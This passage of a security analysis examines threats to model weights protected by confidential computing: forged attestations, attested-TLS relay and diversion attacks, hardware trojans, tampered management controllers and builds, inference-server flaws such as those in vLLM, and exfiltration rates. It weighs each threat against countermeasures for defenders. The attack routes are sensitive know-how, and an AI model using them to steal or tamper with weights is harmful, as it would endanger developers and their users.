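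Intel has had comparable failures. *Crypto x AI* describes ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that let malicious software extract secrets from SGX programs and forge attestations. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-cost processor for personal computers, by running his own microcode. Intel can't patch this because the key is in the chip's permanent fuses.

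A state would probably prefer exploiting flaws like these to pressuring a vendor, because it wouldn't need a cooperative executive or a court order and could keep a flaw secret for years. The main limitation is that a key or seed taken from one chip can normally be used to forge attestations only for that chip, while a vendor's root key can be used to forge them for any of its chips.

### Attested connections that lead to the wrong machine

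In July 2026, news reports described a flaw in attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. Attested TLS is meant to assure one party that the other end of a connection is inside a genuine TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that an attacker can silently redirect such connections to another machine, and that none of seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this.

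The reports combined two attacks from separate studies:

| | Diversion | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The connection goes to a compromised machine that presents its own valid attestation | The attacker's machine presents attestation evidence from a genuine machine as its own |
| What the attacker needs | The attestation key of any one machine in the world | The private key that the genuine machine uses for the connection |
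| What researchers tested | Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard | Seven binding methods for attestation during the connection's opening handshake |
| Result | Both protocols vulnerable | All seven methods vulnerable |

Diversion works because attestation identifies the software and the type of chip but not whose building the chip is in. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, says TEE.fail and WireTap have since put the attack into practice.

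For the relay study, Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They started with a version that already fixed diversion, to see what remained. The seven methods put different values into the signed report, such as a random number chosen by the client, the server's public key or a combination of several. None tied the report securely to the keys that encrypt the data sent afterwards. The researchers think attestation during the handshake may be unable to do this at all.

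The result depends on the attacker having the genuine machine's private connection key. Sardar and colleagues argue that this is more plausible than it sounds, because a program may generate the key badly. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could return numbers that weren't random enough while reporting success. A thief who can predict those numbers may be able to work out a key without reading the TEE's memory. Sardar and colleagues don't show that anyone has done this to an attested connection.

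Commercial products had the weakness too. Sardar writes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an extensive review of Meta's AI system by the security company Trail of Bits missed the relay attacks. As of September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast as vulnerable.

They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because the flaw they describe scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, while the hardware attacks they compare it with scored lower or had no score. That comparison is misleading. TEE.fail, one of those attacks, has no score largely because the vendors consider physical attacks out of scope, yet it gives an attacker the key needed for diversion.

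Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the research broke one way of tying attestation to a connection, not the hardware's root of trust. He works for Anjuna, which sells a competing approach, but he is right about the flaw's scope. The key-release service encrypts the decryption key for the attested environment, so a thief who only redirects the connection gets a key he can't decrypt. To get a usable key, he needs either the private key from inside the TEE or an attestation key to forge his own report.

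Several fixes are under way. The software company Privasys moved attestation to after the handshake in September 2026, and Sardar has proposed a standard that does the same, which researchers are still analysing. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting that each new connection's key came from inside the protected machine, and blocking outgoing data until that check succeeds. These fixes should stop a thief from using a genuine machine's attestation as his own. They can't help when the vendor's key has signed a false report, because the thief can tie that report to his connection as securely as a genuine machine can.

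### What the countermeasures would stop

Defenders have proposed five main ways to reduce these dangers. No single one deals with all three powers:

| Countermeasure | Against false attestations | Against doctored firmware | Against policy edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only registered chips | Strong against a key from another chip, weak against a vendor's root key | Weak | None |
| Require two vendors' roots | Strong if both roots vouch for the same machine | Some, if one component checks the other | None |
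| Log signatures publicly | Some, if the service rejects anything unlogged | Some, on the same condition | Some, if the log includes policy changes |
| Use the developer's own root of trust | Strong against pressure on the vendor | Strong only if the developer also controls the firmware | None |
| Keep the key service offline | Some | Weak | Strong against remote intruders |

#### Registered chips

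A list of approved chips stops a thief whose key comes from a server he bought, but it does much less against someone with the vendor's root key. Sakurai's design relies on the vendor's certificates, so a thief who can issue them could certify his own key under a registered chip's identifier. He might not have to search for the identifier, since the organisation's published certificates contain it.

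A developer could keep a list of the attestation keys it trusts, so that a newly certified key would not match. Sakurai considered this and rejected it because the keys change with every security update. Updating the list would be a nuisance for a company with thousands of ordinary servers, but the extra work seems worthwhile for a developer protecting a few hundred machines that hold its best model. The list still wouldn't stop a vendor that knows the secret from which a registered chip derives its key. AMD's attestation keys for cloud providers have a similar limit, because AMD manages the seeds from which they are derived.

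#### Two vendors' roots

A thief who needed false statements from two unrelated vendors, and had a 50% chance of getting each, would have a 25% chance of getting both. But requiring two signed statements helps only if they provably describe the same machine, as TEE.fail showed with a borrowed GPU attestation.

Data Center Execution Assurance, a design that Sakurai reviews, is meant to provide that link by connecting the processor's attestation to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) certified by the cloud provider. The TPM keeps its own keys and can sign its own evidence. A physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds to produce a signed statement, a trivial delay when loading a large model. But TPMs have flaws too, and one published attack, TPM-Fail, needs no physical access.

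If a developer relied on both Intel and Nvidia, China would have to steal from two companies, but one American court could give orders to both. A developer worried about American compulsion would need a second root of trust from a company outside American reach, and there are few of those.

#### Public logs

Websites have faced a similar problem, because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities, could secretly certify an impostor. The remedy was a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) explains that such logs keep authorities from issuing bad certificates "without getting caught". According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple similarly publishes every production build of its cloud AI service in a log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an entry.

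A log of approved software does nothing against a forged attestation, because the forger can copy a measurement from the log. Vendors would also have to log every attestation key they certify, so that a second key for a registered chip could be detected. Catching the thief after the weights are stolen is too late, so the key-release service should refuse any certificate, firmware version or policy change that hasn't been in the log for, say, a week. This would also delay urgent security updates, so the developer would need a well-guarded exception for them.

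*Double Blind Evals* offers another reason for confidence: an operator can't use the vendor's firmware to target one victim, because the firmware is identical for every user. This is a fair reply to fears about the operator, but a vendor under orders could sign a special version for one customer, and without a log nobody else would see it.

#### The developer's own root of trust

A developer can avoid depending on a vendor's keys by using hardware controlled by the developer's own keys. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes several open designs for the component that checks a machine's firmware at startup, including one that authenticates firmware chosen by the owner. In some of these designs, each stage of startup measures the next, and the attestation keys depend on the results. Modified firmware then gets different keys even if it has a valid signature, so a service that checks for the expected keys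 would reject it.

This would protect a European laboratory from an American order to a chipmaker, or an American laboratory from a theft at Intel. The thief would then target the developer's own signing key, which a young AI company may guard less well than Intel would. Open designs also contain bugs, which *Mjolnir* uses AI agents to find. If the main processor still runs its vendor's microcode, the vendor can still change how that processor behaves.

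#### An offline key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected for particularly risky models, and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. If a developer loads a model ten times a month and connects the service for half an hour each time, thieves can reach it for 5 of the month's roughly 720 hours, or less than 1%. A patient state could wait for one of those windows, so the bigger benefit may be that staff know how many requests to expect, and an eleventh would be suspicious even if its attestation passed every check.

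The same arrangement makes it much harder to edit the policy from a stolen administrator account, because the account can't reach the service most of the time. It doesn't stop an insider who is in the room when the service comes online. Moving the service into a TEE, as RAND effectively requires for SL4 and SL5, can stop administrators from controlling the policy, but it makes the developer even more dependent on the chip vendor's keys.

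Keeping the key service offline suits a laboratory that runs a secret model on a few machines. A company that serves millions of customers starts and restarts servers all day, so its key service has to stay available. Its staff can't examine every request, so a forged attestation is hardest to notice there.

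## Implants placed before the machine is measured

Attestation can only show that a machine's measurements match a list of approved values. An implant (hidden hostile hardware or software) can pass this check if it was already present when the developer drew up the list, because the approved values then include it. It can also pass if it sits in a part that nothing measures, such as the wiring of the board or a circuit inside the chip that signs the attestation.

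Suppose a developer starts a new server and records its firmware hash as the approved value. If somebody altered the firmware in transit, the developer has approved the altered version, and the server will pass every later check. A developer who got the value from the firmware's maker would notice the mismatch, unless the tampering happened at the maker. In either case, comparing firmware hashes would not reveal an extra chip on the board. As Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, attestation evidence is only as useful as the verifier's ability to interpret what it shows about the platform and the code.

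A state could plant something at any of five points before the first measurement:

| Point of entry | What an implant could reach | Could attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and fabrication | Anything the chip handles in plaintext, including weights and keys | No, because the chip itself produces the evidence |
| Board assembly | Signals between chips, including encrypted memory traffic | Rarely, because no hash covers the wiring |
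| Firmware and management controllers | Control of the server outside the TEE, and sometimes its startup code | Often, if an honest component measures the altered firmware |
| Shipping | The same as for boards and firmware | Altered firmware often, added hardware rarely |
| Software build | Everything inside the TEE | No, once the developer has approved the altered program |

### Chip design and fabrication

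A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify an accelerator during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms". The chip would keep signing genuine attestations, because its attestation key and approved software would still match what the verifier checks for.

Getting the weights out through a trojan would still be difficult because a large model is spread over many accelerators. In a rack of 72, each one might hold about 1.4% of the weights at a time. A trojan that leaks a key would be far more useful.

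In 2013 researchers led by Georg Becker worked out how to sabotage a random number generator without adding any wires or transistors. They took a design based on the generator in Intel's processors and changed only the doping, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves. The altered generator could leave an attacker only about four billion possibilities to try, yet its output still passed standard tests of randomness. With such a generator, a TEE's fresh key pair might come from a set small enough for an ordinary computer to search. The thief would only have to record the encrypted weight-decryption key on its way to the machine, and the trojan would never have to send anything. Software can reduce this danger by mixing in randomness from a second source.

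Becker's team did not manufacture its altered generator, but in 2016 a University of Michigan team produced a chip with a different trojan. A tiny capacitor in the chip slowly charged while a program ran an unusual sequence of instructions, then gave that program administrator privileges. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to trigger it.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state planted a trojan in a commercial processor. Doing so would be hard, because the state would need someone inside the vendor or the foundry and would have to fit the circuit into a design as complex as Blackwell's, which has 208 billion transistors. It might also have to do this years before the chips reached the target laboratory. But an OC5 operation has years to work, and one trojan could affect every customer.

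The clearest confirmed case of a rigged design is much older. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to foreign governments. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the details in 2020. The machines were genuine and worked as the manufacturer intended, so an attestation of authenticity would have reassured the buyers without revealing the weakness.

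### Board assembly

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards during manufacturing, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. The case for worrying about implants shouldn't depend on this disputed story.

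In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins showed that the basic technique is possible. He soldered a $2 chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall with about $200 worth of equipment, then used the chip to gain administrator access. Administrator access would not be enough to read the weights on a server with a TEE.

Two other kinds of board implant would be more dangerous to a protected server. One is an interposer on the memory connection, like those used in TEE.fail and DDRop. If a factory worker fits it, the data centre's guards never see an intruder. The other sits between the processor and a separate TPM, the chip that signs evidence about how a machine started. The security company NCC Group showed in 2018 that a device there could falsify the measurements on their way to the TPM, which would then sign them.

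### Firmware and management controllers

Nearly every business server contains a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators run the machine remotely. The BMC has its own operating system, firmware and network address, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws*. Nvidia, whose DGX H100 servers rely on these controllers, warns that they often run outside normal security monitoring and use third-party firmware, and that a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect.

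These controllers also have many flaws. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new ones in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro, Huawei and others. runZero found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet and another 120,000 on internal networks, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The following month, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed ways to bypass the login in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware. A careful developer would not connect its controllers to the internet, but a supplier or an earlier customer may have had access to them before the developer did.

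Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, tested the second possibility in 2019. It rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the controller's firmware and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, the change was still there. Eclypsium named the attack Cloudborne and says such implants also survive reinstalling the operating system. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported that attackers had put malware in the controllers of HPE servers, where it blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed.

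A TEE reduces the damage an implant can do. Network cards and other devices can read a server's main memory without going through the processor, and Weis warns in *Protecting Data In Use From Firmware And Physical Attacks* that without proper controls they may be able to read any of it. If the memory belongs to a TEE, a hostile device should get only ciphertext. Eclypsium has warned that a backdoor in a DGX server's controller could give an attacker control of all the software on the machine, including language models. That is accurate for an unprotected server but probably overstates the danger when the model runs in a TEE.

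A state that tampers with a server before delivery could fit an interposer and alter the controller's firmware at the same time. It might then have both the physical access and the software control that DDRop and TEE.fail require.

Whether attestation reveals altered firmware depends on which component measures the firmware. In slides for a 2022 workshop, Minnich describes service processors that both supply a server's first startup code and measure it. A hostile service processor could measure the approved code and then supply different code. Google addresses this with its own security chip, Titan, which sits between the stored startup code and the main processor. Titan checks its own firmware first, then the server's, and only then lets the rest of the machine start. This protects Google against many tampered boards, but only if Titan itself is sound when it arrives.

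### The Eclypsium and Nvidia demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of attacks on the machines that run AI models. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes it as a partnership with Nvidia to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

The researchers remotely changed a model's weights while it was in use. In one scenario, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the attack took less than a minute, users saw no sign of it, and two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings. Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

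The demonstration relies on the gap between checking a model and running it. According to Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a sufficiently privileged component can change what is in memory "after the normal verification steps have completed". Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest place to start.

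This was sabotage. Theft is harder because it requires copying the whole model, whereas changing a model's answers may take only a few altered values. A component that can rewrite weights in memory can probably read them too, but sending a one-terabyte model would take more than two hours at one gigabit a second, a common speed for a management controller's network port.

Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The reply suggests the demonstration did not defeat those protections, so it is better evidence of what can happen without a TEE than of a weakness in one.

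Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Eclypsium sells checks on whether AI hardware and its supply chain are authentic and uncompromised, and it announced in December 2025 that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). Nvidia was launching a new security platform around the time of the demonstration. Even if the attack is real, the demonstration may be a poor guide to how often anyone will use it.

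### Shipping

Interception in transit is the best-documented way for a state to install an implant. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 US National Security Agency newsletter leaked by Edward Snowden. It described how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to targets around the world, took it to a secret location, installed implants, repacked it and sent it on. Photographs showed workers opening a Cisco box. The newsletter also described an implanted device that connected to the agency's servers after several months. An earlier leak, a catalogue published by *Der Spiegel* in 2013, included an implant that hid in the startup firmware of Dell servers.

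Cisco said it had not cooperated, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The documents are almost certainly genuine, and they show that one leading state did this routinely. They predate modern TEEs, so they are not evidence that such an implant would defeat one.

To intercept a shipment, an attacker must know which box is going to the target. Cisco later began sending some equipment to addresses with no apparent connection to the customer. An AI developer could similarly take servers at random from a distributor's stock, but that is hard when it orders whole racks months in advance. Buying through distributors also brings a risk of counterfeit chips, which are entering global distribution channels according to *AI’s hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026).

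### The software build

An implant in the approved program is probably the most useful kind for a thief. The program normally handles the plaintext weights, and attestation would still pass because it confirms that the server is running the version the developer approved, which includes the implant.

The best-known case is the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose network software many government agencies used. In 2020 hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service put malware on its build server. Whenever the company compiled its product, the malware replaced one source file with an altered version and then put the original back, so programmers who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the compiled product and shipped it. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies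 and nine federal agencies.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" and want developers to vet everything that goes into it, including compilers and packaging tools. They cite a 2016 talk showing that a vendor's tools for building protected programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced the tools. They also recommend starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

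In a laboratory attack for *Hands Off* (2026), Stojaczyk and Tinoco used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory. They explain that security tools focused on the main processor miss the attack. Their company, Stealthium, sells a tool that detects it. A module with the same access could look for the weight-decryption key, which is small enough to hide in ordinary traffic.

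Reproducible builds are a strong defence against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, because a copy that a second party built from the same source wouldn't match the doctored program. This requires every stage, from compiling the program to packaging the final image, to give identical results each time. Where that isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest comparing the finished program with its source using analysis tools, though this takes more judgement and could miss a subtle change.

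The method fails when everyone uses the same compromised source package or compiler. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating logins that took half a second too long found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux. A contributor who had spent more than two years earning trust within the project had hidden it in the official release packages, which included activation code missing from the public source repository. Two people who both built from those packages would have got matching, infected programs. The same happens if both use a compiler that inserts a backdoor, a danger that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Building with several unrelated compilers helps guard against a compromised compiler.

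### How well inspection works

Under the draft SL5 standard, developers should test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that memory isolation keeps the host out, attestations are valid and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. For critical hardware, the draft also calls for physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how often these checks would find an implant.

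Sampling is unlikely to catch a few altered machines. If a state tampers with 5 accelerators out of 10,000 and the developer inspects 500 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is about 23%. If every chip contains the trojan, any sample will include it, but the tests still have to detect it, and a trojan can stay inactive until it receives a trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

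An extra component on a board is easier to find with X-rays than a changed transistor, and an attacker who expects X-rays can prepare for them. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put its pagers through airport security scanners and noticed nothing before Israel detonated thousands of them in September 2024. Specialists would inspect a server more carefully than Hezbollah inspected its pagers, but they would be looking for something much smaller.

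Electron microscopes can find changes inside a chip. In 2023 researchers in Bochum, Germany, photographed four chips and compared the pictures with design files that a second team had secretly altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the changes, and the three they missed were all in the newest chip, made on a 28-nanometre process. Other researchers have used microscopes to detect changed doping of the kind Becker's team proposed. But today's accelerators have much smaller features than the chips tested in Bochum, and the method destroys the chip and requires the vendor's confidential design files. The method also can't find a trojan that was in the design files from the start.

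Thiergart and colleagues therefore want protection to begin earlier. Chipmakers would use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacturing and integration, screen staff who can reach critical components, and impose the same rules on subcontractors, down to their suppliers' suppliers. These measures would make it harder to recruit an insider unnoticed. But the developer has to rely on the chipmaker to carry them out, and a state may have influence over the chipmaker.

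Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, could remove some of the places where an implant can hide. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI tools may now make such proofs much less work. A developer could verify the code that handles the weight-decryption key and the firmware that enforces isolation. The proof would still hold only if the chip behaves as its manual describes, so it would not rule out a trojan added at the foundry.

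### Why supplier diversity is hard

Thiergart and colleagues also recommend using several suppliers for critical components where feasible, and other safeguards where the market offers too little choice. Frontier accelerators are one such market. Nvidia dominates it, and the main alternatives come from AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC manufactures leading chips for all four, so a developer can buy from two of them and still depend on one foundry. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most of the high-speed memory.

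The American government's Trusted Foundry programme certifies chip manufacturers for sensitive work, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can't use it unless they are contracting for the government. The programme has also traditionally relied on older manufacturing processes than frontier accelerators need.

Even a wide choice of accelerators might not protect the weights. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 10% chance of shipping hardware with an implant. If the developer runs the same model on both, the thief needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19%. Using two suppliers reduces the risk of theft only if the thief has to defeat both products, which lowers the chance to 1%. The draft standard does this for network encryption by passing data through two encryptors from different suppliers. Accelerators can't work this way,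 because each has to process its share of the weights in plaintext.

Using different suppliers is more useful for the parts that check other parts. A security chip from one company can verify another company's firmware, and an independent device can limit how much data leaves the building. A state would then need implants in both supply chains.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of trusted hardware point out that implants threaten every kind of computer. A server without a TEE has the same chips, boards and firmware, and an implant in its network card could read the weights directly from main memory. Developers who gave up attestation would be no safer from a compromised factory.

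They add that measurement catches tampering after the machine is set up. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, explains that after a restart a measured machine is either in a known state or loses its trusted status. The verifier checks exactly what loaded, not just whether it had a valid signature, so it can detect even a malicious driver with a genuine signature. An intruder who breaks into a server in March therefore can't easily hide in its firmware until December. That forces a state to get in earlier, at a supplier, or to break in again after each restart.

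The reply is right that implants are no argument against using a TEE. But Wisehart's assurance excludes "extensive physical modifications and tampering", which a state could arrange at a factory or a shipping warehouse. If an implant was installed before the machine was first measured, the machine can keep passing the same check for as long as the developer uses it. A developer that treats a valid attestation as a reason to inspect less hardware is therefore misreading it.

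## Exploits against the inference code that holds the decrypted weights

A thief can exploit a bug already in the approved program without having to plant anything there. Attestation shows which program started but not whether it has bugs, and the program has to read the weights to run the model. For example, a customer could send a malformed image that triggers a bug in the image decoder and lets him run his own instructions inside the program. The processor treats those instructions as part of the program, so they can read the plaintext weights. Nvidia excludes such flaws from its threat model because the hardware works as designed throughout the attack.

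A TEE can also make such an intrusion harder to notice. It disables debugging and tracing tools that a hostile operator could abuse, but a developer's security team uses similar tools to find intruders. The team has to rely on logs from inside the protected environment, which an intruder there may be able to falsify. Restarting the environment helps because it removes code that exists only in memory, so the thief has to exploit the flaw again.

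### Where outside data enters

Every part of the system that processes data from outside gives an attacker a chance to exploit a mistake. Security engineers call all these parts together the attack surface. For a typical serving system it looks like this:

| Part | Data it processes | Who can supply that data |
|---|---|---|
| Request handling | Prompts, images, audio and video | Any customer |
| Clients for the network, name lookups and the key service | Replies from other machines | Whoever controls the host machine or the network |
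| Model loader | Weight and configuration files | Whoever prepares or stores the model |
| Accelerator drivers | Messages from the accelerator | The host machine, or a tampered accelerator |
| Operating-system kernel | Network packets, disk contents and hardware signals | The host machine |
| General libraries such as PyTorch | Whatever the other parts pass on | Any of these people |

Engineers must secure a protected environment against the machine it runs on, as well as against customers' requests, which usually worry them most. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a thief who controls the host can impersonate the servers that the protected program contacts. If the program's key-service client has a bug in the code that reads replies, the thief may be able to take over the program by sending a malformed reply. If the client fails to check certificates properly, the thief can intercept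 its exchange with the key service.

The kernel has a similar problem, because its developers wrote most of it on the assumption that hardware can be trusted. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated an attack called Heckler, in which a hostile host sends false hardware signals to protected virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors to get past their login checks. The attack doesn't require physical access to the server. Linux developers have since changed the kernel to block it.

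Machine-learning software may be an especially easy target. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that it was "shockingly insecure", even compared with other software. He blamed the rush to market, the enormous number of dependencies, and GPU firmware that usually nobody outside the vendor had audited. The documentation for some widely used tools even warned that they were not meant for secure environments.

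### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Nevo's assessment has held up well. Researchers have since found serious flaws in most of the popular programs for running models, including vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and Nvidia's Triton Inference Server:

| Software | Type of flaw | Access needed | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, image and video handling | Leaked memory address and memory corruption | Ability to send a request | Attacker runs code | Version 0.14.1 |
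| vLLM, prompts sent as numbers | Memory corruption | An account | Crash, possibly running code | Version 0.11.1 |
| vLLM, model loading | Ignored security setting | Ability to supply a malicious model | Attacker runs code | Still present in 0.14.1 |
| vLLM, links between servers | Unsafe deserialization | Access to an internal port | Attacker runs code | Version 0.8.5 |
| Triton, Python component | Leaked memory name and misuse of shared memory | Ability to send a request | Attacker runs code | Release 25.07 |
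| PyTorch, file loading | Unsafe deserialization | Ability to supply a malicious file | Attacker runs code | Version 2.6 |

Deserialization turns stored or transmitted data back into objects a program can use. Python's traditional format for this, pickle, can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a malicious file can run the attacker's code.

The image flaw in vLLM is the most relevant to weight theft because an ordinary customer could reach it. Operating systems load programs at random memory addresses so that someone who can corrupt memory doesn't know which addresses to target. A faulty error message revealed one of those addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit a separate bug in a video library to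 run code.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that vLLM requires no login by default, and that the attack was possible even when the operator required an access key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker could take over the whole system without any action by anyone else. Orca Security, which sells cloud security, reported no publicly confirmed attacks using the flaw.

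In August 2025 the security company Wiz reported that an error message in Triton revealed the name of a private memory region. An outsider could use that name with a normal memory-sharing feature to take over the server. Wiz warned that an attacker could steal the models on it.

Updating a library can make a program vulnerable even if the program's own code stays the same. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes how vLLM passed numerical data from users to PyTorch's loading function without enough checking, which had become dangerous because PyTorch had turned off one of its safety checks by default. In April 2025, a researcher had already shown that a malicious file could run code through PyTorch's loader even with the setting PyTorch recommended for untrusted files.

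Fixes can also be incomplete. vLLM has a setting that should stop it from running code supplied with a model. In January 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *Remote code execution in vLLM* described a flaw that let attackers run code while a model was loading. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that the fixes for this flaw and an earlier one missed two files, which still ignored the setting. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* adds that the remaining flaw mainly affected people who loaded models from two families.

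Model-loading flaws are much less useful for stealing a developer's own model than for attacking people who download models from strangers. The developer loads weights that it encrypted itself, and with a suitable cipher the program rejects any file altered without the key.

Flaws in internal connections are more serious in confidential computing than ordinary security bulletins suggest. *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (Cybersecurity Help, 2026) lists one that let an attacker run code because vLLM deserialized untrusted data. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported another, which had no fix at the time, in LMCache, an add-on that saves a model's intermediate results for reuse. Attackers can exploit the LMCache flaw only if the operator has made the server reachable over a network, so a firewall would normally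 be a good defense. But a TEE is supposed to work even when the thief controls the host and the network, and such a thief may also control the firewall.

Using several serving programs may not help much either. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported the same unsafe way of receiving messages in software from Meta and Nvidia, in vLLM, and in its rival SGLang. Programmers had spread the flaw partly by copying code from one project to another.

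Nobody is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model through any of these flaws. The largest developers write much of their own serving software, and outsiders can't tell whether it has fewer bugs. But these developers use many of the same libraries, so some of the same flaws probably affect them.

### What AI-assisted bug-finding changes

AI has made such flaws much easier to find. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan asked OpenAI's o3 model to look for a known flaw in a file-sharing component of the Linux kernel. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts, and during his tests it also found a serious one that nobody had reported. That August, AI systems in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

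In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in FFmpeg, a video library, for 16 years. An attacker could take over vLLM through a flaw in a video decoder like FFmpeg's.

Whether this helps thieves or defenders more depends on how thoroughly the defenders search. Suppose a program has N exploitable flaws, the defender finds and fixes each with probability d, and the thief finds each with probability a. If their searches are independent, the expected number of flaws left for the thief is:

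N × a × (1 − d)

Here is what might happen with invented numbers:

| Program | Flaws (N) | Thief finds (a) | Defender fixes (d) | Left for the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, before AI | 20 | 5% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Large, with AI on both sides | 20 | 60% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Small, with AI on both sides | 1 | 60% | 90% | 0.06 |

In this example, AI makes the large program slightly less safe even though the defender improves enormously. The small program is 20 times safer than the large one. Real searches aren't independent, since two people using similar AI tools will often find the same flaws, which favours a defender who searches first.

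A frontier developer can reasonably expect to search its serving code for flaws before a state does, because it can check the code with its best unreleased model before any customer can send requests to it. A state may have to use weaker models, although it can spend more on running them and may already know of flaws that its own specialists found.

Fixing flaws is slower than finding them. When Anthropic announced its results, more than 99% of the flaws its model had found were still unpatched. Nevo warned in 2024 that capable attackers could break into the channels through which researchers report flaws, and a backlog of thousands of unpatched flaws makes those channels much more valuable to a state. Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. RAND allows seven days to install critical updates on production systems, a limit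 it set for defence against criminal groups and insiders. That now looks generous, because AI speeds up the comparison.

### How long the weights take to leave

A thief who exploits a flaw can read the weights but still has to get them out. The time this takes is the size of the model divided by the rate at which data can leave. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, which would take about 2.2 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second, a modest speed for a server, and about 2,500 years at 100 bits per second.

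The bandwidth limit has to be physical, because an attacker who has taken over the server can switch off a software limit. RAND suggests cables with restricted bandwidth for SL4, much like the hardware limits that Thiergart and colleagues propose for weight enclaves.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Nevo noted that models still work reasonably well with only 4 of every 16 bits in each weight. Many large models also consist of several partly separate networks, and one-eighth of such a model might be enough for particular tasks. Together these reductions leave a thirty-second of the original, or about 31 gigabytes, which changes how safe some of RAND's suggested limits look:

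| Output limit | Time for the full terabyte | Time for 31 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4 minutes |
| 5% of the model per year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 7.5 months |
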